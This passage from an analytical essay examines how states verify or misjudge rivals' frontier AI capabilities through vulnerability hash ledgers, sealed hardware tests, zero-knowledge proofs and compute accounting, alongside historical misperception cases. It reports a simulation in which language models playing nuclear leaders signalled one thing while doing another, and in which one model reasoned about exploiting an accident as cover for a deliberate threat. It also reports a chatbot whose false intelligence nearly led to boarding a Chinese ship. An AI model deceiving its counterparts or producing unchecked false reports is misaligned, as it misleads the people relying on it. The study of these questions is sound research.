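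Anthropic later extended the method to a public ledger, which contained 7,349 hashes on November 2, 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the contents of each hashed document, including the affected project, the time of discovery, instructions for reproducing the flaw and a separate hash of the attack code. Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, even if it withdraws the finding. This rule prevents a sender from cheating by publishing hashes of a thousand guesses, revealing the few that turn out to be right, and deleting the rest.

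The dates are less reliable. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than when Anthropic calculated or published the hash. An outsider who wants to prove when a hash appeared needs a copy of the ledger saved at the time. A government that used hashes as a signal would have to give them directly to its rival or publish them somewhere it did not control.

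Outsiders have used the ledger to check Anthropic's broader claims, with mixed results. About five months after the launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed flaws and 245 withdrawn ones in the ledger, and questioned Anthropic's claim that over 91 percent of the findings reviewed were real. Withdrawals do not always indicate mistakes, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry if someone already knew about the flaw or if an edit to the details produces a new hash. Anthropic's dashboard also reported 421 fixed flaws when the ledger showed only 202, which is harder to explain.

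A hash cannot settle every disagreement about a capability. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) said that Anthropic withheld details and "just says 'trust us'". It also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. An opened hash proves that Anthropic had a description of a flaw by a certain date, but not that another model would have missed the flaw, or even that an AI found it.

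In a crisis, a state could get faster results by letting its rival choose which hashes to open, a technique cryptographers call *cut and choose*. Suppose the state sends hashes of 100 flaws in the rival's own software, and the rival picks five at random to open. If half of the 100 were fakes, the chance that all five were real would be less than 3 percent. If 20 were fakes, the chance would be 32 percent. Five real flaws would therefore convince the rival that most of the 100 were probably real, but not that all of them were.

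The sender would give up five flaws and keep the other 95, at least until the rival found them for itself. The 95 might not stay usable for long. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that developers had repaired before Anthropic reported them.

### Testing inside sealed hardware

Neither a solved challenge nor an opened hash proves that a particular model did the work. The two governments could establish this by running the model and the test together on a computer that neither of them can look into. Many processors already have security features that make a basic version of this possible. The test would proceed in four steps:

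1. The two sides agree on a test program and inspect its code.
2. The chip loads the program, calculates its hash and signs the hash with a secret key built into the hardware, so that both sides can confirm which program is running.
3. The sender supplies its model and harness in encrypted form, and the rival does the same with its questions. Only a chip running the agreed program can decrypt them.
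4. The chip runs the test and releases the score with a signed certificate, but nothing else.

A whole-number score from 0 to 100 contains less than seven bits of information, far too little to smuggle out a copy of the model. But each additional test releases a little more, and an attacker may also be able to learn something from the chip's power use or response time.

The main difficulty is finding a chip that both sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes untrusted suppliers and unsolved technical problems among the drawbacks of this approach. A state that makes the chip might hide a backdoor in it to forge certificates or steal the other side's data. The paper suggests scanning the finished chip and comparing it with the published design, but lists this as a problem that still needs research. It also proposes small "trusted clusters"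 of computers that both sides can physically guard. A single test of one model would need only one such cluster, and setting that up is much easier than replacing the chips in every data centre.

### Proving a score with mathematics

A *zero-knowledge proof* could make it unnecessary to trust a chip. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The classic illustration involves two balls that differ only in colour and a colour-blind man who suspects they are identical. He holds them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and then shows them to a friend, who has to say whether he did. If the balls were identical, the friend would have about a one in a million chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the man that the balls differ, without telling him which ball is which colour.

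To apply the idea to AI, the sender first publishes a hash of its model. The rival then reveals the test questions. The sender runs the model and produces a proof that the model with that hash achieved a certain score, and the rival checks the proof on its own computer. The hash comes first because a sender that already knew the questions could train a model on the answers. The proof covers the model's calculation, so human experts could not secretly supply the answers. The rival learns the score and usually something about the model's structure.

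The biggest obstacle is that the sender needs far more computing power to prove it performed a huge number of arithmetic operations correctly than to run the model. A cyber attack would also be much more complicated to prove than answers to a list of exam questions, because the proof would have to cover the model's tools and the network's responses. The method therefore looks better suited to small models and short tests than to the capabilities most likely to matter in a crisis.

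### Letting a third party inspect the model

Third-party inspection needs the least new technology. The developer gives outside experts access to the model, and they run their own tests and publish the results. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and reported, in a text reproduced by OODA Loop, that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks and find and exploit flaws by itself, work that would take human professionals days. The testers had explicitly told the model to attack and given it network access.

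The method depends on the inspector's independence. If Britain reports on an American model, Beijing may suspect it of helping an ally. A neutral country would be more acceptable, though it might lack the experts and computers to test a frontier model properly. The inspectors also learn a great deal about how the model behaves, and one of them could pass this on.

Anthropic's programme for reporting software flaws shows how much the choice of inspector can matter. The company used six outside security firms to check its findings. By November 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, confirmed 94.2 percent of them, and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 88 percent of cases. But in the cases that Garrity could compare, Claude had rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while the volunteers and companies that maintain the software had rated only 51.3 percent that way.

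These comparisons cover different sets of flaws, and Anthropic says maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude cannot see. But a rival government would probably give more weight to the maintainers, because Anthropic did not choose them.

### Proving that there is nothing more

A state can use any of these methods to prove that a model got a low score, but the model might be an old one, or one the state trained to fail. In either case, a zero-knowledge proof of the score would be valid but misleading. Even if the state is honest, better elicitation may later reveal abilities nobody knew about. Generous and colleagues, who work at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, warn that silence should not reassure anyone either, because states would keep militarily useful breakthroughs secret.

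To make an upper-bound claim credible, a state has to account for everything that could contradict it. Baker and colleagues divide this task into four parts. The rival must be able to confirm that:

- the state produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it claims;
- those models have the properties it claims, such as a particular test score;
- declared activities account for all the work done in known data centres;
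- there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A cheating state will choose whichever part is easiest to evade. If inspectors have a 95 percent chance of detecting cheating in the first three parts but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state will build one and face a 30 percent risk of being caught. Better tests of the declared models would not change that risk.

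The third part requires *compute accounting*, which works somewhat like a financial audit. The state declares what chips it has and what it has used them for. Monitoring devices measure how much computing the chips do, and inspectors re-run parts of the declared work on trusted computers to check that the results match. The declared jobs must add up to the total work measured.

Inspectors cannot re-run everything, so many proposals rely on random samples, including Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for verifying AI training. If 1 percent of the declared pieces of work are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1 percent are false, the chance falls to 26 percent. Imprecise sensors leave a similar gap. If they can measure the total work at a site with 10,000 chips only to within 5 percent, the state could secretly use the equivalent of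 500 chips.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers. In principle, any one layer could verify compliance by itself if it were complete, and using several would protect against one failing.

| Layer | Evidence it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip has done | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
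| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Measurements such as power use, to compare with declared work | Small violations may disappear in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Contradictions between different people's accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
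| National intelligence | Human sources, cyber espionage and intercepted signals | Other countries find it hard to check |

The last three layers could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but they work best against large projects. If each of 200 people who know about a violation has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. If only ten people know, the chance is less than 10 percent. A state could probably evade the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

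The paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews. It reports a plausible answer to every technical problem it identifies, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined attacker. It was a working paper and had not been formally peer reviewed.

More importantly for a crisis, the proposal covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. It is suitable for checking whether a state is training its next frontier model, but much less helpful for finding a model the state already has. A government could have trained the model before monitoring began, stored a copy, and kept enough chips outside the system to run it on a small scale. Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even on that scale.

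A state might therefore do better to make a narrower claim, such as that no declared data centre has trained a model using more than a certain amount of computing power. The rival would still have to decide whether this limit addressed its worry, since better algorithms could produce a more dangerous model within the limit.

### When monitoring reveals too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identify a trade-off in all arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to convince each side that the other is complying, but the same information may help an enemy plan an attack or overcome a defence. If one state needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach an agreement, even if both would have kept it.

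In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, suppose an agreement to limit military AI would be worth 5 to A. B will sign only if it can inspect all of A's data centres, but knowing their locations would help B attack them and so lower A's chance of winning a war by 8 percentage points. A could then expect to lose about 8 in later bargaining, so it would refuse. If another method of inspection lowered A's chance of winning by only 3 points, A would accept.

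Sealed hardware and zero-knowledge proofs ease the trade-off because a state can use them to answer a question about a model without revealing the model. They do much less to protect the location of a data centre, which inspectors need in order to install sensors or check for undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues note that information about where AI chips are could also help states enforce an agreement. A government that fears a preventive attack might see that information as a list of targets.

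The trade-off is usually easier to manage for a lower-bound claim, because the sender can choose one capability to demonstrate and keep the rest of its programme closed. To support an upper-bound claim, it has to open the places where it could be hiding something, which may include its most sensitive military sites.

### What could work within days

Anthropic allows itself up to 135 days to open its hashes, about ten times the length of the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis. The wait protects software users by giving them time to install repairs, but it also means that disclosed flaws are what Anthropic calls a "lagging indicator" of what its models can do. Governments could speed up most of the methods by preparing in advance. The times in the table are rough estimates, because there is no public record of rival governments using any of these methods on frontier AI in a crisis.

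| Method | Time needed during the crisis | What the two sides need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed challenge | Hours to days | Unused problems, agreed rules and a safe place to run the test |
| Hashes that the rival chooses to open | Hours to days | A stock of evidence in an agreed format |
| Sealed hardware | Hours to days | Chips and a test program that both sides have inspected |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Probably too long for a frontier model | Software for producing the proof and a great deal of computing power |
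| Third-party inspection | Days to weeks | An inspector that both sides accept, with access to the model |
| Compute accounting | Minutes to consult records, months to create them | Declarations, sensors and a long record of past activity |

A sealed challenge seems most practical for two governments that have prepared little. The AI may need very little time. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview developed one sophisticated attack on Linux in less than a day, at a cost of under $2,000. Writing fair problems and agreeing on the rules would probably take longer than solving the problems. A neutral laboratory could prepare problems in peacetime, replace them regularly in case they leaked, and release them only if both governments asked.

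Compute accounting is the hardest method to introduce during a crisis. Sensors installed on the first day would show what the chips did from then on, but not what model the state had trained the year before. Installing them would also mean admitting foreign inspectors to data centres just when an attack seemed most likely. A state that has to reassure a rival within days with an upper-bound claim therefore depends almost entirely on monitoring that began long before the crisis.

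An earlier agreement would also make it easier to interpret a refusal. A government that refuses a rival's sudden demand for a test may be hiding a powerful model, a weak one or an unrelated military secret. Under nuclear inspection agreements, states can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could define refusal itself as a violation.

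## How the receiving state misreads the evidence

A refusal to allow a test, a successful test, an unpublished result and a new data centre can each have several explanations. The receiving government has to choose between them, often quickly and with little knowledge of how the other side works. If it chooses wrongly, the result is a *misperception*, a gap between what a state believes about its rival and what is true. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from twentieth-century history and from experiments on ordinary people. The evidence involving AI is much thinner, and consists mainly of Chinese military writing about a Go program, a news report based on unnamed sources, and a simulation.

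### Old beliefs and new evidence

Jervis, who drew the distinction between signals and indices, used diplomatic history and laboratory psychology to describe the main psychological mechanisms in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Officials interpret new evidence in the light of what they already believe, which is hard to avoid because most evidence is ambiguous without a theory about it. But some beliefs can be reconciled with any evidence. The political scientist Ole Holsti found that when Soviet behaviour became less hostile, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, attributed the change to weakness rather than goodwill. The Soviets could therefore do very little to improve his opinion of their aims.

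Jervis also expected officials to hold a belief longer if contrary evidence arrived a little at a time, because they could explain away each piece separately. News about AI often arrives this way. An analyst who thinks a rival is far behind can dismiss one new model as a copy and attribute the next one's results to a well-chosen test, until a model such as DeepSeek-R1 is too good to dismiss.

Governments also tend to see a rival as more centralised than it is. An official knows how much confusion and infighting goes into his own government's decisions, but sees only the results of the other side's. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American U-2 aircraft collecting air samples near the North Pole lost its way and flew into Soviet airspace. In a letter the next day, Khrushchev asked Kennedy whether the intrusion, which Kennedy had not ordered, was a provocation, and pointed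 out that the Soviets could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

Jervis's third mechanism is the assumption that one's own peaceful aims are obvious. Dulles once said that Khrushchev did not need convincing of America's good intentions because he knew the United States was not an aggressor. If that were true, Soviet leaders would have had no defensive reason to arm, so any new Soviet weapon would have been evidence of aggression. Soviet leaders could reason the same way about American weapons. Each side then arms in response to the other and treats the other's response as proof that it was right to suspect aggression. Jervis calls this a *spiral*.

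An American official who thinks of frontier AI as a commercial product, or as a defence against hackers, could misread China's reaction to a new American model. If Beijing responded by expanding its cyber forces, the official might conclude that it was preparing to attack, without considering that Beijing was afraid of the model.

### Officials who need a particular answer

A government can make all these errors while sincerely trying to find the truth. In *motivated reasoning*, people have a stake in the answer, so they accept welcome evidence easily and look hard for faults in the rest. Jervis thought in 1976 that the evidence for wishful thinking among leaders was weaker than many people assumed. Later scholars, especially Richard Ned Lebow, gave it a larger role. Lebow's examples include the Argentine junta, which needed a success at home in 1982 and persuaded itself that Britain would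 not fight for the Falkland Islands.

An agency may engage in *threat inflation*, presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports, because its budget depends on that danger. The people involved need not be lying. If an air force asks its own analysts how many missiles the enemy will build, and promotes those who worry most, it will get high estimates from people who believe them.

Yarhi-Milo's study of how leaders judge adversaries found that intelligence organisations relied heavily on the rival's military inventory, while political leaders gave more weight to vivid personal impressions. An agency that counts chips and a president who remembers a striking demonstration could therefore reach different conclusions about the same country's AI.

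### How receivers respond in experiments

Costly signals are supposed to overcome these problems, because a receiver can ask whether a bluffing state would have accepted the same cost. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) tested this by having some people send signals and others receive them. The senders broadly followed the theory and used sunk costs to show that they were serious, but the receivers, contrary to the theory, gave way about as often when the sender had paid nothing as when the sender had sunk costs.

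This gap matters because a government usually plans a signal by imagining how it would react itself. If a costly demonstration makes the rival no more likely to give way, the state has gained nothing and may wrongly conclude that the rival drew the intended inference and decided to fight anyway. However, Quek's players were not trained analysts, and their signals concerned resolve rather than capability.

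In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme that would set back a state that wanted a bomb. The people who became more trusting in response to such signals were mostly those who needed reassurance least, so the signals pushed Americans' views further apart.

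This result is awkward for the theory, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a peaceful Iran would be four times as likely as a hostile one to make a certain concession. A person who thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Iran is peaceful should raise that to about 90 percent after seeing the concession. A suspicious person who starts at 10 percent should rise to about 31 percent. Both should move by about 20 points, so a suspicious person who hardly moves must think the concession is weaker evidence than the trusting person does.

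The study dealt with intentions, and with members of the public who had no responsibility for the outcome. But something similar could happen in a government that receives evidence about a rival's AI. Officials who already take the rival seriously would accept the demonstration, while those who don't would find reasons to doubt it. The demonstration might then intensify a cabinet argument without changing the policy.

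### When an error is a reasonable inference

A rationalist would object that many supposed biases are sensible responses to poor evidence. The suspicious person in the Iran example may believe that a hostile Iran would also have signed, to escape sanctions. If a peaceful Iran was only 1.25 times as likely to make the concession, the person's estimate that Iran is peaceful should rise from 10 percent to only 12. Such a small change is stubborn if the person chose the theory to protect an old opinion, but not if Iran had cheated before. Researchers cannot easily distinguish these cases if they record only how much people change their estimates.

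Rational states can also end up in something like Jervis's spiral. Andrew Kydd showed in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) that two states that want only security may still arm against each other if neither can be sure of the other's aims. Jervis accepted much of this. He argued that people who judged a rival correctly were often no more open to evidence than those who got it wrong, and that their preconceptions happened to fit the facts. Historians know how each crisis ended, so the evidence for the correct judgement looks more obvious to them than it was at the time.

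How the sender should respond depends on why the receiving government misjudged its AI. If the government had poor information, a well-designed test should help. If it has an interest in keeping its mistaken view, or holds a theory that lets it dismiss any result, a better test may achieve little, and the sender would do better to find out which officials are persuadable and what evidence they would accept. Both kinds of error have occurred historically, often in the same case.

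### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket it had designed as an intercontinental missile. The launch was strong evidence of what one rocket could do, but almost no evidence of how many the Soviets had. Khrushchev made claims about the numbers himself. In November 1959, for instance, he claimed that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year.

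Many Americans believed that the Soviets were building a large lead in missiles, which became known as the missile gap. American intelligence agencies disagreed about its size in ways that matched their interests. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave the highest forecasts, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Kennedy used the gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, after American satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the official estimate was that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States.

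Khrushchev's bluff worked for a time, partly because Sputnik had made it plausible and partly because powerful Americans had reasons to accept it. But Kennedy sped up American missile programmes in early 1961, so the Soviet Union faced a faster build-up without having the missiles it had boasted about. A state that exaggerates its AI capabilities could provoke the same reaction.

### Iraq's missing weapons

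A state can also fail to convince others that it lacks a capability, as Iraq did under Saddam Hussein. Iraq destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, partly in secret and without proper records, and then misled United Nations inspectors for years about what it had owned. Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for the weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Saddam also wanted Iran to suspect that he still had some, which meant he was trying to reassure the United States and deter Iran with the same evidence.

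American analysts knew about the earlier deception and interpreted later Iraqi behaviour in light of it. Woods, Lacey and Murray (2006), who studied captured Iraqi documents for the American military, give an example in *Saddam's Delusions*. Before the war, American intelligence intercepted an order from one Iraqi commander to another to remove references to "nerve agents" from radio instructions. The Americans took this as an attempt to hide the weapons, but the Iraqis were trying to remove leftovers of the old programme to comply with the inspections.

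A presidential commission found in 2005 that analysts had tended to treat missing evidence as a sign of Iraqi deception. If finding weapons and finding none both count as evidence of weapons, no inspection can change the conclusion. Analysts still had reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had lied before and could not produce records it had never kept, but their certainty was unreasonable.

Scholars still disagree about how deliberate the ambiguity was. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that Iraqi leaders tried harder to comply than Duelfer's account suggests, but struggled to control their officials and feared the consequences of admitting past violations. If so, Washington also overestimated how well coordinated Saddam's government was.

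### The RYaN warning programme

In 1981 the Soviet leadership feared that the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack, and ordered its intelligence services to look for preparations. The programme, called RYaN from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", required officers abroad to report signs such as lit windows at defence ministries late at night, the movements of senior officials and unusual activity at blood banks.

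Each indicator had innocent explanations, but an officer who saw an indicator was supposed to report it without explaining it. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that he and his colleagues sent alarming reports they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them. Officials in Moscow then saw reports from several capitals that seemed to confirm their fear, but the reports were not independent, since they all resulted from the same list of instructions.

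The programme also used an early form of machine analysis. According to a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB fed about 40,000 weighted items of data into a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength. The model fixed American strength at 100. Soviet officials regarded a Soviet score of 60 as the minimum for safety, and by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. A precise score can make a fear look like a measurement, but this one depended on weights chosen by people who had already decided what counted as strength.

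The board concluded that Soviet leaders had been genuinely afraid in 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The historian Simon Miles disagrees, arguing in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the exercise did not bring the two sides close to war. RYaN is therefore better evidence of how a warning system can reinforce its own warnings than of how close such a system has come to causing a war.

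### Misreading a rival's AI companies

Jervis's point about centralisation applies directly to AI, because companies own the most visible systems. DeepMind's AlphaGo is the best-documented example. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. According to Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the first victory led the Chinese military to hold seminars on what it meant for war, and some of its strategists saw Go as comparable to a commander's planning.

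Chinese military researchers linked AlphaGo to American state power, according to Xiao (2025), whom Patell and Guest quote. But the American government had not commissioned AlphaGo, and when DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they reportedly required that the military not use their technology. A Chinese analyst who saw AlphaGo as a Pentagon achievement would have misunderstood who built it and why.

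The Chinese researchers' broader conclusion was more defensible. Patell and Guest point out that the American government can buy what its companies build, and has awarded contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In that sense, the researchers anticipated a connection that later became real. But the evidence shows what researchers wrote, not what Chinese leaders believed. Military researchers who want money for AI have a reason to stress an American threat, as the US Air Force had with Soviet missiles.

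A rival that treats companies and government as a single actor will also misread quarrels between them. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes a letter in which three senators accuse the Pentagon of "harassment" of a leading American AI company that would not let its products be used in fully autonomous lethal operations. A foreign analyst could reasonably conclude that the military lacked access to something it wanted. An analyst who assumed central control might instead suspect that the company and the Pentagon had staged the dispute to hide their cooperation.

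Marketing adds to the confusion. Even specialist technology journalists overestimated GPT-6 Astra's gains on the ARC-AGI-3 games by comparing scores from two different harnesses, and a foreign ministry working from translated headlines could easily make a larger error.

The receiving state could also overcorrect and dismiss every company claim as advertising, including those that outsiders have confirmed. For example, outsiders have confirmed many of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found. A claim's credibility depends on whether someone with a different interest has checked it, but headlines seldom include that information.

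Caution is even easier to misinterpret. A laboratory may delay a model because it is dangerous, does not work or has drawn a regulator's objection. It may stop publishing its methods to keep them from criminals. A suspicious rival sees either step as the start of a secret military programme, just as Iraqi efforts to comply looked like concealment. Some in Washington have had the same suspicion about China's emphasis on practical uses of AI. They learn nothing from Chinese models if they would treat an impressive one as proof of strength and a mediocre one as proof of concealment.

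### A chatbot's error and a Chinese ship

Governments increasingly use AI to interpret evidence about their rivals, and the AI can introduce new mistakes. One such mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 18, 2026). In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme through the Middle East.

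The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives CNN's account of how this happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified intercepts and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, which went out across the military. Officials examined the intelligence more closely just before the operation was due to begin and found the error.

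The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. A chatbot's answer on a screen obviously needs checking, but the same answer in the standard format of an intelligence report looks as if a professional has already checked it. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed which checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

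All of this rests on unnamed sources. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four people told CNN the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. CNN's sources called the intelligence "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and neither the Pentagon nor the command where the intelligence originated responded to its questions. The three senators asked for investigations of this incident and of a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting system had reportedly used outdated map data. But their letter was based on public reports, so it does not confirm either story.

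Although the error concerned a ship's cargo rather than a rival's AI, it is relevant to the searches where AI is most tempting, those with a huge number of cases, almost all of them harmless. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries weapons components, and a system flags 99 percent of the ships that carry them and 1 percent of the ships that don't. The system will flag about 100 harmless ships for every ship it finds with components, so a flagged ship has only about a 1 percent chance of carrying them. An analyst who hears that the system is "99 percent accurate" may assume the chance is about 99 percent.

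If the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing would have seen American aircraft and armed men seizing a Chinese ship in the middle of a war. It could not have observed the chatbot. It would have had little reason to believe an American explanation that software had caused the mistake, because a government that had boarded the ship on purpose could have said the same. The tendency to see rivals as centralised would also have made a deliberate provocation seem more likely than a mistake.

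Chinese state media reacted calmly once the story was public. The Global Times article *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) presented the episode as an accident and quoted Chinese experts who wanted the two countries to manage such risks together. But Feng was writing months later about a boarding that never took place, and an American news organisation had already published an explanation.

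### Language models as crisis leaders

Kenneth Payne, a strategy researcher at King's College London, has studied what happens when language models do all the interpreting. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

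In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne gave each a number that was not shown to the models. Nuclear threats and alerts began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that model was informed.

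| Model | Average forecast error in open-ended games | Average bias in forecasts | Average error when it expected too little escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 135 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 172 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 179 |

A positive bias means that opponents went further than the model had predicted, so GPT-5.2 tended to overpredict restraint and Gemini to underpredict it. Claude's bias was close to zero, but only because its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. When it underestimated how far an opponent would go, it was off by 172 points on average, more than the distance from no escalation to nuclear threats.

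Some of the mistakes resemble those in Jervis's book. When Claude went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration" and apparently did not consider that it might be deliberate. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels they exceeded its signals 70 percent of the time. Its opponents did not adapt, although they had a record of its earlier moves.

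The most dramatic errors came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out, and in one game it signalled 350 on the second-last turn but acted at only 80. Gemini noted this pattern and predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop at a conventional mobilisation because it feared Gemini's nuclear superiority. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war. In another game that ended the same way, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. A government that consulted such a model could receive a forecast that ignored a danger the model had already described.

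Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, and opponents could not tell them from deliberate attacks. Models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents. Claude, for example, reasoned that an accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, because the opponent would see both as part of a plan. Opponents de-escalated on the next move after only 25 percent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level.

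These results are a weak guide to how real governments would behave. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against other models, but it played only four. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the rest of the story, because the deadlines were part of particular scenarios. He also gave the leaders personalities and described one as unpredictable, which makes it less surprising that models playing that leader wrote about the advantages of unpredictability. Averages on the escalation scale depend on numbers that Payne assigned. A model's written reasoning may also not be what produced its choice.

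The games also had no human players for comparison. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested, and he stresses that nobody is proposing to let such models make nuclear decisions. His games are more relevant to a government that asks a model what its rival will do next.

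For such a government, the choice of model might matter a great deal. Claude playing against itself used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear threats. But the games used different scenarios (a contest between a rising and a declining power for Claude, and a test of an alliance for GPT-5.2), which may explain part of the difference.

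## How fear of a rival's AI leads to racing, sabotage or attack

A government that judges its rival's AI correctly may still neglect safety to catch up, sabotage the rival's programme, or go to war before the rival gets stronger. A state that shows its strength to win a concession therefore takes a risk even if the rival believes it. The evidence for this is mostly formal models and strategic argument, with some support from the history of nuclear weapons.

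### Trading safety for speed

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as advanced AI or a new biological weapon. Each state starts the race with a fixed research capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The winner uses the technology, which works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally.

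Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − η, where η is *enmity*, the harm of losing to this rival. If η is 0.9, a safe victory for the rival is worth 0.1, not much better than a disaster.

State 1 wins with probability *e*<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*mk*<sub>2</sub></sup>). The number *m* is the race's *decisiveness*, or how much a lead in performance matters relative to luck. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 98 percent chance if *m* is 20. Highly decisive races are usually more dangerous because a state that gives up a little speed for safety can lose almost all chance of winning.

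The model has three information settings: neither state knows either side's capability, each knows only its own, or both capabilities are public. Moving from the first setting to the second never reduces the danger, because a state that discovers it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety.

### When revealing a capability makes a race safer

Making private capabilities public can either raise or lower the risk. This is easiest to see in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. If capabilities are private, the stronger state chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + η). If they are public, it chooses its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1, so a state that knows it is barely ahead chooses very little safety.

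The table applies these formulas to four races, with enmity at 0.9 and each state's capability equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.44.

| Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Risk of disaster if private | Risk of disaster if public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 26% | 89% |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 26% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 74% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 74% | 56% |

Two strong, closely matched states are fairly careful while neither knows how close the other is, but both become less careful once they find out. If one is far ahead, openness helps, because the leader can be careful without losing its lead and the laggard gains nothing by rushing.

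The risk in this extreme case, averaged over all possible pairs, is about 49 percent in both settings, so openness mainly changes which races are dangerous. The difference matters more when decisiveness is lower. In simulations with the same values, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer when *m* was below 6 and riskier above that. If luck plays a large part, even closely matched states gain little by cutting corners on safety, and public information lets them see this.

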